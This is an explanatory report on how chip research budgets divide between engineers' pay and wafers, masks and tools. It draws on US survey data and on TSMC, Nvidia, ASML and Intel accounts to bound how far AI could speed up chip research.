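# Share of semiconductor research spending on engineers versus wafers, masks and tools

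## What a chip research budget pays for

Semiconductor research and development is the work of making each generation of computer chips faster, smaller or cheaper than the last. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing, under layers of metal wiring. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by laying down films, printing patterns on them with light, and etching away the unwanted parts.

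The industry does two kinds of research. Process development works out how to manufacture a new generation of chips, or "node", such as "3-nanometer". Chip design develops a particular product for an existing manufacturing process. David Fried of the equipment maker Lam Research, writing for the industry association SEMI, notes that process development needs an entirely different set of engineers and skills.

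The labor share of a chip research budget is the fraction spent on wages, benefits, stock-based pay and temporary staff. The rest is the non-labor share. Part of that is the physical share, which covers wafers, masks, tools, cleanrooms and the cost of running them, but not software licenses or bought-in services.

### Process development: from simulation to pilot line

When a manufacturer wants a new transistor shape for its next node, its device engineers first feed a proposed recipe into a physics simulator. The simulator calculates the structure that the recipe would leave on the wafer, then how much current that structure would carry and leak. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip-design software from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this as a way to try out transistors before spending tens of millions of dollars on silicon experiments. At this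 stage the manufacturer is paying for salaries, software licenses and computing time, and has not yet processed any wafers.

After simulating a process, engineers still need test wafers, which a fab (a chip factory) processes for research and never sells. In Fried's account, engineers build a set of wafers, measure them, adjust the process steps and build another set, repeating this many times until the full sequence is final. Process engineers choose the settings and technicians keep the machines running. Each round uses wafers, gases, chemicals, and time on production-grade tools and on the electron microscopes used to inspect the results. Fried argues that simulation can replace much of this work, running the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days instead of months. This is a vendor's estimate, since Lam sells the software.

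Nearly half the steps in making a chip use a plasma, a reactive gas that etches or deposits material, and an engineer has to find the right pressure, power, gas flows and temperature for each. Each experiment costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, the plasma tool and the microscopy, according to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), also from Lam. Engineers therefore test something like a hundred combinations out of potentially many trillions. The Lam team simulated one such task, etching a deep, narrow hole, and charged players $1,000 per recipe plus $1,000 per batch of recipes. The best engineer spent $105,000 to reach the target. Engineers with more than seven years' experience spent roughly half as much as newcomers to make the same progress. These sums exclude the engineers' pay, so part of what a company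 gets for a senior engineer's salary is lower spending on experiments.

On older nodes, a batch, or lot, of 25 wafers went through 200 to 500 process steps; at 16 nanometers and below, a batch may go through 1,000 to 2,000, according to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (2026). Process integration engineers make these steps work together. They study wafer maps, equipment logs and images of defects to find which step spoiled the result. To save time and money, they often use short-loop wafers, which go through only part of the sequence.

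A contract chipmaker passes on what it has learned to its customers in a process design kit, a package of rules and models they use to design their chips. The kit's version numbers roughly show how far the work has moved from simulation to silicon. Wong and colleagues explain that versions 0.1 and 0.3 are based entirely on simulation. Version 0.5 adds measurements from short-loop wafers and early test chips, version 0.9 has full measurements from silicon, and customers use version 1.0 for production. Customers had version 0.3 of the kit for Intel's 18A process in September 2022 and version 1.0 in July 2024. Intel launched its own processors on 18A in January 2026.

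Before starting volume production, the manufacturer uses a pilot line, a small fabrication line, to develop the complete process and prove that it works repeatedly. The pilot line needs operators, equipment engineers and specialists in yield (the fraction of chips that work). It is the most capital-intensive part of the research because it also needs a cleanroom and a full set of tools before it can finish its first wafer. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *American Semiconductor Research* (2022) describes five phases of research between an idea and volume production, and places the "valley of death", where many promising ideas stop, at prototyping and piloting.

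### Chip design: from specification to first silicon

When a company plans to sell a new AI processor that another firm will manufacture, its program managers and architects first set targets for performance, power, area and cost, and divide the chip into blocks. At this stage, the company pays for salaries and some computing.

Engineers then write code that specifies what the chip does on every tick of its clock. Wong and colleagues estimate that engineers write only about 20–30% of this code from scratch in most large modern chips. They reuse the rest from earlier products or license it from suppliers such as Arm. License fees count as non-labor spending, even though they don't buy anything physical.

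Verification, which checks that a design works as intended before anyone manufactures it, takes up to 70% of total project effort, and chip design companies usually employ more verification engineers than any other specialists. One full round of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of processor-core hours, and companies rent cloud servers when they don't have enough of their own. Meanwhile, programmers write the chip's basic software on emulators, which are large arrays of programmable chips that imitate the new design about 1,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. An emulator is expensive but needs no wafers from the new process.

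In the next step, layout, physical design engineers use licensed software to turn the code into logic gates, place the gates on the chip and route the wires between them. They then check the result against the manufacturer's rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages.

A chip project uses no silicon until tape-out, when the finished layout is handed over for manufacture. The manufacturer then makes a mask set, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip, and processes the first wafers. A mask set costs tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced processes. First silicon typically arrives 8–12 weeks after tape-out, and customers can pay for priority to shorten the wait by several weeks.

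When the chips come back, engineers mount them on test boards, look for faults and run samples hot to see whether they fail early. The first version rarely goes into production. Fixing a small fault may require new masks for only a few metal layers, but a serious one sends the team back through design and verification and usually requires a whole new mask set. Each new version adds mask and wafer costs and months of engineers' pay.

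For most of a chip design project, nearly all the money goes on people, software and computing. Physical spending comes in lumps near the end. Process development, by contrast, uses wafers and tool time almost from the start.

### Four kinds of company

How a company's budget divides depends heavily on which of these two jobs it does. The Semiconductor Industry Association distinguishes four main types.

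Foundries, such as TSMC and GlobalFoundries, make chips that other companies design. Their research is mostly process development, so labor's share of the spending is probably low and the physical share high. In its annual report for 2025, GlobalFoundries lists its research expenses as personnel, materials, software licenses and intellectual property, facilities, supplies, outside consultants, and depreciation on research equipment.

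Fabless companies, such as Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Apple, design chips but own no chip factories. They buy masks and wafers from a foundry for each new product, and their labor share should be the highest of the four types of company. By the association's figures, they account for about 55% of private-sector semiconductor research, so any industry-wide average will lean towards design.

Companies that both design and make chips, such as Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments, should fall between those that only design them and those that only make them, depending on how much of each kind of work they are doing that year. In its annual report, Micron (2025) attributes changes in its research expense mainly to the number of development wafers it processes, the products it develops, personnel costs and the cost of advanced equipment dedicated to development.

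Equipment makers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research develop the machines used to make chips. They pay mechanical, optical and software engineers, buy parts for prototypes, and run wafers to show that a machine works. It is hard to guess what share of their research spending goes to engineers, because engineering is costly but a prototype machine can be too.

When a foundry buys a lithography machine for its pilot line, it records the purchase as a physical cost, but part of the price covers the salaries of the engineers who designed the machine. The same is true when a design-only company buys masks. The labor share of one company's research budget therefore understates how much human work went into the research across the whole supply chain.

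### Expense, capital expenditure and depreciation

Even for a single company, the split depends on the accounting. A company expenses salaries and test wafers, which means it counts their full cost in the year it incurs them. When it buys a machine that will last for years, it records the purchase as capital expenditure and spreads the cost over the machine's life as a yearly charge called depreciation. Research expense in company accounts normally includes the depreciation but not the purchase.

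The main US government survey follows the same logic. *U.S. Business R&D in Semiconductor-Related Industries* (Moris and Rhodes, 2024) lists the survey's non-labor costs as materials and supplies, depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for intangible assets), royalties and license fees, equipment cheap enough to expense immediately, and purchased services. Capital expenditure appears separately, and adding it to the total without first subtracting depreciation counts the same machines twice.

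Suppose a company spends $60 million a year on research staff, $15 million on wafers, masks and materials, and $10 million on software and services. It also buys a $75 million tool that lasts five years and is then worth nothing, so the tool depreciates by $15 million a year.

| $ million | Tool counted by depreciation, every year | Tool counted at purchase, year 1 | Tool counted at purchase, years 2–5 |
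|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wafers, masks, materials | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Software and services | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tool | 15 | 75 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **160** | **85** |
| Labor share | 60% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Physical share | 30% | 56% | 18% |

The research is the same in both columns. Over the full five years, the company spends $500 million, $300 million of it on people, so the labor share is 60% by either method. The two methods can give different labor shares for a single year or for a company that is growing. If the company buys more tools each year than the year before, depreciation lags behind purchases, and the labor share in its accounts will be higher than the labor share of its current cash spending.

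Research spending also depends on when a company considers development finished. Micron treats a product's development as complete once the product passes internal tests of performance, function and reliability, but it usually starts processing wafers before those tests finish. Those wafers add to research expense, so the figure can change with the date on which a product passes. Research and production can also share tools. GlobalFoundries, for example, subtracts expected downtime for research when it calculates the production capacity of its factories. When tools are shared, a company has to decide how much of their cost to count as research.

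### Why the split matters for forecasts

AI systems can take over work that engineers do at a computer. Chip companies already use them to search through possible chip layouts, a task that suits AI because software can score each attempt. Kanarik and colleagues write that automating process engineering could evoke scenarios in which AI "effectively learns to build more of itself". But engineers who work faster still need wafers and machines to process them. How quickly AI could improve the chips it runs on depends partly on how much of chip research does not speed up with better software.

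Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, is the rule that the share of time one part of a task takes limits how much speeding up that part can speed up the whole. If the part that can't be sped up takes a fraction *s* of the original time, the whole task can become at most 1/*s* times as fast, however fast the rest becomes.

Forecasters can use the non-labor share of a research budget as an estimate of *s*. In the invented company, depreciating the tool gives a non-labor share of 40%, and so a maximum speed-up of 2.5 times. Counting the tool's full cost in the year of purchase gives a maximum of 1.6 times in the first year and 3.4 times in each of the other four. For US semiconductor research, where labor made up about two-thirds of the cost in 2021, the maximum is roughly three times.

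Shares of spending are only a rough substitute for the shares of time that Amdahl's law uses. A design team that waits 8–12 weeks for its first chips is paid throughout, so the budget counts the wait as labor even though faster engineers would not shorten it.

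## What government surveys find

Chip companies spent $49.3 billion on research in the United States in 2022, 64% of it on labor. Chip machinery makers spent another $5.4 billion, 57% of it on labor. For all US manufacturers, the labor share was 61%. These shares come from *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, a table of costs by industry from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation.

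The two-thirds figure is for 2021. Moris and Rhodes reported that labor accounted for $31.1 billion of the $47.4 billion chip companies spent on research that year, or 66%. Labor's share was 58% of the $5.3 billion spent by chip machinery makers and 63% for all manufacturing.

### How the survey works

Both sets of numbers come from the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey, which NCSES runs every year with the Census Bureau. It covers for-profit companies with at least ten employees in the United States. For 2023, the Census Bureau drew a sample of 46,000 companies from a population of 1,157,000. The sample always includes the companies with the largest research budgets, which matters because a few companies do much of the semiconductor industry's research spending.

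Companies are required to answer the survey, but only 71% of the sample did in 2023. Those that answered made up about 94%, by size, of the companies with a record of doing research. When a company leaves a line blank, analysts estimate it from the company's public accounts, its earlier answers or the ratios at similar companies. NCSES flags any figure if more than half of it comes from these estimates and adjustments for missing companies. None of the chip industry's cost figures for 2022 is flagged.

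One coordinator in each company receives the questionnaire and collects answers from accountants, research managers and the personnel department. The survey counts overhead as research spending if it is clearly associated with research. It leaves out routine product testing and quality control, unless they are integral to a research project. Chip factories do a lot of both, so companies have to use some judgment in deciding what counts as research.

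The industry codes are less precise than the cost lines. Each company gets one code, for the line of business in which it does the most US research, and all of its research counts under that code. If a phone maker designs its own processors, that work counts as phone research. The chip code, 3344, also covers companies that make bare circuit boards, capacitors, resistors and connectors.

### Where the money went in 2022

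The table shows each cost as a percentage of research spending in 2022. It includes software publishers for comparison because their research needs no wafers.

| Cost, % of total | Chips | Chip machinery | All manufacturing | Software publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and benefits | 51.9 | 49.7 | 51.4 | 58.7 |
| Stock-based pay | 9.5 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 16.5 |
| Temporary staff | 2.2 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
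| **Labor share** | **63.6** | **57.0** | **61.0** | **80.3** |
| Materials and supplies | 9.5 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| Depreciation | 5.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Leases and rent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Expensed equipment | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Royalties and licenses | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Purchased services | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Other | 18.5 | 20.7 | 17.9 | 10.0 |

Chip companies divide their research spending much as other manufacturers do. They spend the same share on materials as the average manufacturer, and only about two percentage points more on depreciation. This is surprising for an industry with such expensive factories. The most likely explanation is that a large part of what is counted as semiconductor research is chip design, which uses few materials.

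Even software publishers spend a fifth of their research budgets on things other than labor, so some non-labor spending seems to come with any research staff and is unrelated to wafers or tools.

The survey doesn't report the physical share separately, but its cost categories put rough limits on it. Materials, depreciation, leases and expensed equipment came to $8.1 billion at chip companies, or 16% of the total. If everything under "other" were physical too, the share would be 35%. Even the 16% includes some spending that isn't physical in the sense used here, because depreciation covers purchased software and patents as well as machines, and leases cover offices as well as cleanrooms.

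### What "other" might contain

The largest non-labor line is "other", at $9.1 billion, slightly more than half of chip companies' non-labor spending. NCSES doesn't break it down further. For 2021, Moris and Rhodes combined it with all the other non-labor lines under "all other costs", which totaled $16.3 billion, so that total isn't a measure of spending on wafers, masks and tools.

Much of the "other" category is probably overhead, such as electricity and administration. Some of that overhead may be pay for corporate staff, security guards and cafeteria workers. The survey doesn't count them as research employees because they support research only indirectly, but a company can still charge part of their cost to research.

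Design software may be included there as well. Royalties and licenses came to only $554 million, which looks low for an industry that designs its chips with licensed software and often licenses parts of the designs. The questionnaire has no line for masks, so a design company that buys a mask set from a foundry could reasonably enter it under materials, purchased services or "other".

If "other" costs divided between labor and non-labor in the same proportions as the named lines, the labor share for 2022 would be 78% instead of 64%. The 78% figure is almost certainly too high, because "other" includes electricity and software, which aren't labor, but it shows how much of the uncertainty comes from this one line.

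The survey's cost split also excludes research that a company pays someone else to do. This hardly matters for chips, because such payments are small. NCSES's *Domestic R&D performance, by source of funds, performer, industry, and company size* lists $374 million of them in 2022, less than 1% of what chip companies spent on their own research.

### Reworking the 2021 figure

Two accounting choices raise the 66% figure for 2021. One is counting stock-based pay as a labor cost. Chip companies gave their research staff $5.0 billion in stock in 2021, or 16% of labor costs, compared with 9% for all manufacturing. The companies pay no cash for this, and the amount can change with the share price even if the research stays the same.

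The other choice is to count depreciation instead of purchases of new machines. Chip companies bought $5.0 billion of long-lived assets for US research in 2021, of which 64% was machinery and equipment. Adding this amount without first subtracting depreciation counts some machines twice and makes the labor share too low. Moris and Rhodes don't give depreciation separately for 2021, so the last two rows of this table use the 2022 figure of $2.8 billion.

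| 2021, $ billion | Labor | Total | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 31.1 | 47.4 | 66% |
| Without stock-based pay | 26.1 | 42.4 | 62% |
| With research assets added | 31.1 | 52.4 | 59% |
| With research assets in place of depreciation | 31.1 | 49.6 | 63% |
| The same, without stock-based pay | 26.1 | 44.6 | 58% |

Of these figures, 63% is probably the best estimate of what chip companies were paying for research that year. There is a good case for including stock-based pay, since engineers who received no stock would presumably want higher salaries. Leaving out new machines is harder to defend, at least for a forecaster who wants to know what current research uses.

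The $5.0 billion depends on judgment, because each company decided how much of its investment to attribute to research. The total was 16% of the $32.0 billion that these companies invested in the United States in 2021. If the true proportion were 25%, research assets would be $8.0 billion, and the labor share after removing depreciation would be 59%.

For 2022, leaving out stock-based pay lowers the labor share from 64% to 60%.

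### Changes from year to year

Between 2021 and 2022, chip companies' research spending rose by $1.9 billion but labor costs by only $0.2 billion, so the labor share fell by two percentage points. Two years are too few to call this a trend. Part of the change came from a $0.3 billion fall in stock-based pay, and companies may also have classified some costs differently.

Across all industries, labor's share of research spending has barely changed. It was 69% in 2021 and 68% in 2022, and the cost lines in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* imply 70% for 2023.

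The survey's totals for 2022 and earlier include some spending that did not meet its definition of research. Some companies stopped reporting such spending during the 2023 round. NCSES describes the resulting fall in the 2023 total as meaningful but will not revise the earlier years.

Much of that money may have been reported under "other". Across all industries, spending in that category fell from $101.9 billion in 2022 to $93.2 billion in 2023, while wages and benefits rose from $369.9 billion to $387.6 billion. If chip companies made the same kind of correction, their actual labor share in 2022 was a little higher than 64%.

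The survey now covers 2024. *Useful Stats*, a series from SSTI, an American organization that follows innovation policy, reports research spending of $765 billion across all industries that year, up 6.9% from 2023.

### Researchers and technicians

Labor costs include technicians' pay as well as engineers'. Moris and Rhodes counted 93,000 research employees at chip companies in 2021. About 80,000 of them, or 86%, were researchers, a category that covers scientists, engineers and their managers. About 9,000 of these researchers had doctorates. Another 10,000 employees were technicians, and about 4,000 were clerical and other support staff.

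The survey doesn't divide pay between researchers, technicians and support staff, but a rough estimate is possible. If every employee cost the same, researchers would account for 86% of labor costs, or 56% of all research spending. Technicians and support staff surely cost less than average, since wages and benefits averaged about $287,000 per full-time-equivalent employee, which is a lot for a technician. If they cost half as much per head as researchers, the researchers' share would rise to 60% of all research spending.

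Thinking work probably accounts for 56–60% of chip research spending, in a year when labor as a whole accounted for 66%. Even this range includes some physical work, because the survey counts process engineers as researchers even when they are operating etching machines.

Chip machinery makers had 14,000 research employees in 2021, but only 8,000 were researchers, and the other 6,000 were technicians. The same method puts researchers' share of these companies' research spending at between 33% and 42%. Labor as a whole made up 58%, almost as high a share as in research on chips, but a good deal of that labor is building and testing machines.

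### Design and process development in one row

The survey's most serious limitation is that it combines chip design with process development, so a company that has never owned a cleanroom is in the same row as one that runs several pilot lines. It also includes research on things other than chips. About $9.3 billion of the research that chip companies did in 2021, a fifth of the total, was for software products and software embedded in other products. This figure is rough because more than half of it is an estimate to make up for missing answers.

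A small part of the survey hints at how spending on design alone breaks down. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company* shows that chip companies did $3.4 billion of research with outside money in 2023. Labor made up 81% of that spending and materials only 2%, much the same as at software publishers.

In 2021, foreign companies paid for 91% of this outside-funded work. Under the survey's rules, a foreign-owned subsidiary must treat its parent as an unrelated customer, so a good part of the $3.4 billion probably paid for the American design offices of foreign chip companies. If so, a labor share of about 80% is a reasonable guess for chip design.

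This guess allows a rough estimate of the labor share at companies with factories. The Semiconductor Industry Association attributes about 55% of private chip research to companies that only design chips. If those companies spend 81% of their research money on labor, companies with factories would have to spend about 43% for the average to match the 64% in the 2022 survey. If design companies spend only 70% on labor, perhaps because they also spend heavily on masks and software, the estimate for companies with factories rises to 56%.

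Many companies with factories also design chips, so the labor share of process development alone should be lower still. This calculation is rough, because the association's 55% and the survey may not cover the same companies or places, but it suggests that 64% does not describe either kind of research well.

A separate survey, the Annual Business Survey, covers very small companies and had a sample of 330,000 for 2023. According to NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost*, companies with five to nine employees spent $25.1 million on chip research. Wages and benefits were 60% of this, materials 10%, expensed equipment 3% and depreciation 1%.

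Unlike the BERD cost split, this split includes payments to outsiders for research. Without them, the share for wages and benefits rises to 66%. The agreement with the larger survey is only slightly reassuring, because $25 million is about one two-thousandth of what larger chip companies spend, and a company with nine employees is unlikely to be developing a new node.

### Research outside the United States

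The BERD cost split covers only research done in the United States. It leaves out what American chip companies spend in their laboratories abroad, and what foreign companies spend outside the United States. Companies headquartered in the Americas did about 62% of the world's chip research in 2023, and companies based elsewhere did the rest, according to figures from the market research firm TechInsights reported by DIGITIMES.

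That missing research probably has a lower labor share, if only because engineers abroad cost less. NCSES's *Worldwide, domestic, and foreign R&D paid for by the company and others* shows that, across all industries in 2023, surveyed companies spent $339,400 on research per research employee in the United States and $133,600 per research employee abroad. Lower pay is likely to account for a large part of the gap, although these sums also include materials and equipment, and the mix of work may differ.

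The level of pay affects the labor share even when the research is identical. If a company repeated all the chip research in the 2022 survey with the same number of engineers and the same wafers, but in a country where labor cost half as much and everything else cost the same, the labor share would fall from 64% to 47%. A foundry developing new nodes in Taiwan or a memory maker in South Korea also uses more wafers per engineer than a design company does, which would lower the share further.

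The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, collects data on research spending under four headings: labor, other current costs, land and buildings, and instruments and equipment. The last two are capital spending. The OECD's *Research and Development Statistics* sorts these costs by sector, such as business or universities, and not by industry, so the data don't show spending on chip research separately.

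To make American figures comparable with other countries', NCSES subtracts depreciation and adds capital spending on research. The fourth row of the 2021 table reflects the same adjustment. For comparison with foreign figures in this format, the American figure is therefore about 63% rather than the published 66%.

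## What company accounts disclose

TSMC, the world's largest foundry, spent 41% of its research budget on staff in 2025. Unlike most large chip companies, it publishes a full breakdown of its research expense by type of cost. For most of the others, outsiders have to estimate the share spent on staff from the number of researchers and their likely pay, or from the company's explanations for changes in its research expense.

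### TSMC: a published split

TSMC's breakdown of its research spending is near the end of its *2025Q4 Unconsolidated Financial Statements*, which cover the Taiwanese parent company without its subsidiaries. The *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* put the whole group's research spending at NT$246.4 billion (about $8 billion), and the parent company accounted for 96% of that.

| TSMC parent company, 2025 | NT$ billion | % of research expense |
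|---|---|---|
| Payroll and related costs | 98.1 | 41.4 |
| Consumables | 60.1 | 25.3 |
| Depreciation | 36.5 | 15.4 |
| Repair and maintenance | 13.4 | 5.7 |
| Other | 28.9 | 12.2 |
| **Total** | **237.0** | **100** |

Consumables take up nearly three times as large a share of the budget as materials do at chip companies in the US survey, and depreciation's share is also nearly three times as large as at those companies. Consumables, depreciation and repairs bring the physical share to 46%. It would be 59% if everything under "other" were also physical.

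Even TSMC's research includes work other than process development. The company gives customers design kits and, with its partners, offers a library of about 93,000 ready-made circuit designs and related files. If TSMC counts its part of this work as research, the labor share of process development alone is probably below 41%.

The 41% also reflects a very profitable year. TSMC pays its staff bonuses that depend on profits, and the average labor cost per employee rose 22% in 2025, to NT$4.4 million (about $142,000). If the cost per research employee rose by the same 22%, labor's share would have been 37% at 2024 pay levels, with everything else unchanged.

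When a company publishes no split, the usual estimate of the labor share is the number of research staff times average pay, divided by research expense. TSMC's accounts can be used to test this method. Dividing its research payroll by its average labor cost gives about 22,200 research staff, or 29% of the parent company's employees. The real number is probably lower, because researchers are likely to earn more than the average employee.

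It is easy to get the headcount wrong. TSMC does some of its research centrally and some in individual fabs, where engineers improve the manufacturing process. Suppose an outsider counted only half of the 22,200 people, because the rest worked in fabs, and multiplied by the company's average pay:

11,100 people × NT$4.4 million = NT$49 billion, or 21% of research expense

That is half the published figure. Estimates for other companies could be wrong by as much, particularly if they own factories.

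### Nvidia: an estimate from two growth rates

Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, up from $12.9 billion the year before. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the increase to a 29% rise in pay and benefits, including stock-based pay, and a 79% rise in "compute and infrastructure". The report doesn't give the dollar amounts for these two items, but they can be calculated if the two made up the whole budget.

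Call the previous year's pay *P* and its computing costs *C*, both in millions of dollars:

*P* + *C* = 12,914

1.29*P* + 1.79*C* = 18,497

The solution is $9.2 billion for pay and $3.7 billion for computing. A year later, pay would have been $11.9 billion, or 64% of research expense, down from 72%. Rounding in the published growth rates could change the 64% figure by about one percentage point.

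The weakest assumption is that there were no other costs, since Nvidia also has to pay for masks, test wafers and design software. If these costs made up 10% of research expense in the earlier year and then stayed flat, the labor share in the later year would be 50%. If they doubled, it would be 68%.

Headcount gives a rough check on labor's share of Nvidia's research spending. The company's two previous annual reports put its research staff at about 22,200 in January 2024 and 27,100 in January 2025, an average of 24,650 over that year. In the US survey, labor cost chip companies about $334,000 per research employee in 2021. At that rate, Nvidia's research staff would have cost $8.2 billion in the year to January 2025, or 64% of its research expense. Raising that cost by the reported 29% gives a labor share of 57% for the following year.

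Pay is the weakest assumption in this estimate, because Nvidia has many engineers in countries with lower salaries than the United States but also pays unusually well. About 60% is a reasonable middle estimate for the latest year, lower than the roughly 80% that the US survey suggested for chip design. The difference could be due to Nvidia's spending on computing, some of which probably goes on AI models and other software.

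A large part of the pay is stock. Nvidia recorded $4.7 billion of stock-based pay as research expense in the latest year, according to filing data in edgar.tools' *Stock-Based Compensation*. That is 25% of its research expense, compared with about 10% for chip companies in the 2022 US survey. Excluding stock-based pay, the 64% estimate falls to 52%.

Nvidia values stock awards at the share price when it grants them and spreads the cost over several years. In the latest year it granted 70 million share awards, half as many as two years earlier, but their total value rose from $5.3 billion to $9.4 billion. At the end of the year it still had $14.8 billion of stock-based pay to record across all its departments. Past rises in the share price will therefore keep adding to the labor share of research spending for some time, even without new hiring.

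### ASML: headcount times pay

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, 9% more than in 2024. ASML's *Financial performance* reports this spending as a single total. It covered several generations of lithography machines, wafer inspection equipment, and software.

ASML's *2025 Annual Report* puts the company's total workforce at more than 44,000 full-time equivalents. Estimating the labor share of research spending also requires the proportion of employees who do research and the cost of each researcher. A reasonable guess is that between a third and two-fifths of the workforce does research, at €110,000 to €150,000 per person, including benefits.

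| | Research staff | Cost per person | Labor cost | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14,700 | €110,000 | €1.6 billion | 34% |
| Middle | 16,000 | €130,000 | €2.1 billion | 44% |
| High | 17,600 | €150,000 | €2.6 billion | 56% |

The share of staff who work in research is the weakest assumption. ASML also employs many people who build machines and service them at customers' factories, and some of them probably help with development.

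Chip machinery makers in the US survey had a labor share of 57–58%, just above the top of this range. Higher American pay would explain some of the gap, as would any engineering that ASML buys from suppliers, which counts as a non-labor cost.

### Intel: two kinds of research in one total

Intel spent about $16.5 billion on research in 2024. In its accounts, it reports chip design and process development as one total, without splitting that total into pay, materials and depreciation.

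The headcount method doesn't work well for Intel. Many of its engineers work in fabs that develop one process while producing chips on another, so an outsider would have to guess how many count as research staff. Combining estimates for the two kinds of research works better.

The low estimate for labor's share of Intel's research spending is 48%. This assumes that Intel spends two-thirds of the money on process development, with a labor share of 41% like TSMC's, and one-third on design, with a labor share of 60% like Nvidia's.

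The high estimate assumes that process development takes only one-third of Intel's research spending. Intel's engineers cost more than TSMC's because Intel does most of its process development in the United States. If TSMC's research pay doubled and its other costs stayed the same, its labor share would be 59%. Giving that figure a one-third weight and design's 80% labor share a two-thirds weight yields 73%.

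The range is wide mainly because Intel doesn't say how it divides research between processes and products. The US survey suggested 43–56% for companies with factories, which points to the lower half of the range. About 55% seems the best single guess.

### When a wafer counts as research

All these estimates depend on what each company's accountants classify as research. US accounting rules count designing, building and testing prototypes before production starts, and running pilot plants too small to be commercially viable. They exclude quality control, troubleshooting and routine improvements during commercial production.

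A test wafer counts as research if engineers process it to get a product or process ready for manufacture. Once production starts, wafers normally go into inventory, and their cost moves to cost of revenue when the company sells the chips. The rules give companies some discretion over when to stop counting wafers as research. Micron, for example, does so once a product has passed its internal tests.

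A process often moves from research to production while engineers are still learning a lot from each batch. TSMC's 2-nanometer process entered volume production in 2025, the same year its development reached what TSMC calls the "yield enhancement stage". Engineers trying to raise the yield of a new process may do much the same work on a research wafer one month and on a production wafer the next.

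TSMC spends far more on manufacturing than on research, so a small change in where it draws the line between them could noticeably change the labor share of its research spending. Its manufacturing costs came to NT$1,435 billion in 2025, and about 14% of that was labor. If 1% of those costs were really process development, the labor share of research would be 40% instead of 41%, and if 5% were, it would be 35%.

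Design companies can also record development costs outside the research line. Nvidia, for example, records the costs of its license and development arrangements under cost of revenue. The engineers on such projects may do the same work as colleagues whose pay counts as research.

TSMC follows international accounting rules as adopted by Taiwan. Under these rules, companies expense early research, but once a development project meets certain tests, including technical feasibility and probable future profit, they must record further costs as an asset and spread them over later years. This could lower the research expense of a company with many projects near completion. It probably makes little difference at TSMC, whose parent company had intangible assets of only NT$19.6 billion at the end of 2025. The types it lists are mainly technology licenses, software and patents.

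### When a tool counts as research

Under US accounting rules, a company that buys a tool for one research project and has no other use for it expenses the full price at once. If the company could later use the tool for another project or on a production line, it records the tool as an asset and charges depreciation to research while researchers use it.

A company might expense a custom test rig in full as research when it buys it, but depreciate a standard etching machine that cost the same. Most production-grade tools have an obvious second use, so companies normally record them as research expense only through depreciation.

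TSMC depreciates machinery over five years, so in its sixth year a tool in a research fab adds only upkeep to research expense, although engineers may depend on it as much as before. Depreciation on a new tool doesn't start until it is ready for use. In 2025 the parent company spent 1.7 times as much on buildings, machinery and other long-lived assets as it recorded in depreciation.

If TSMC's purchases of research tools exceeded depreciation by the same ratio, replacing depreciation with purchases would lower the labor share from 41% to 37%. The actual ratio for research could be quite different. One TSMC list of capital spending includes $3.6 billion for machinery, but it combines spending on research tools with spending to maintain existing operations.

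### Development on production equipment

Research accounts for 29% of labor costs at TSMC's parent company but only 6% of depreciation. Some difference is expected because production needs far more machines per worker than research does. But developing a new process also requires a full set of advanced tools, and engineers probably do part of this work on tools that TSMC counts as production equipment, which would widen the gap.

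Some of the cost of those tools may still enter the research budget through wafers. The cost of a wafer that researchers take from a production line includes a share of the factory's labor and depreciation, and the accounts might list the whole amount under consumables. In 2025 the parent company moved NT$122 billion of raw materials, unfinished wafers and finished goods out of inventory and into manufacturing or operating expenses. TSMC doesn't disclose how much of this went to research.

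If the NT$60 billion of research consumables consisted entirely of such wafers, about 14% of it would be factory labor, and the true labor share would be 45%. The 45% figure is an upper limit, because the consumables also include chemicals, gases and bare wafers bought from outside.

The published 41% is too high, rather than too low, if the factory absorbs the cost of development runs, because the engineers' salaries then appear under research while the wafers and machine time appear under cost of revenue. TSMC's accounts are the most detailed of the four companies', but even they don't show which error is larger.

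### What new disclosure rules will add

American companies will soon have to publish part of the split between engineers and other research costs. In November 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, issued Accounting Standards Update 2024-03. It requires public companies to break down each relevant expense line on the income statement, including research, in a note to the accounts. They must give the amounts for employee compensation, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets and purchases of inventory, and describe the rest in words.

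As issued, the rule applies to fiscal years that begin after December 15, 2026, so Intel and AMD should publish their first breakdowns in early 2028, in their annual reports for 2027. Nvidia's should appear at about the same time, since its first affected fiscal year begins around the start of February 2027. Micron's fiscal year begins around September, so its first breakdown is due in the autumn of 2028. ASML also publishes accounts under US rules, and its report for 2027 should include a breakdown.

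Quarterly reports follow a year later. Companies don't have to restate earlier years, so many first filings may give a breakdown for only one year.

For Nvidia, a published figure for research pay would replace the 50–68% range. Under the new rule, employee compensation includes stock-based pay and benefits but generally excludes payments to outside contractors. It is therefore slightly narrower than the labor share, though temporary staff made up only about 2% of chip companies' research spending in the US survey.

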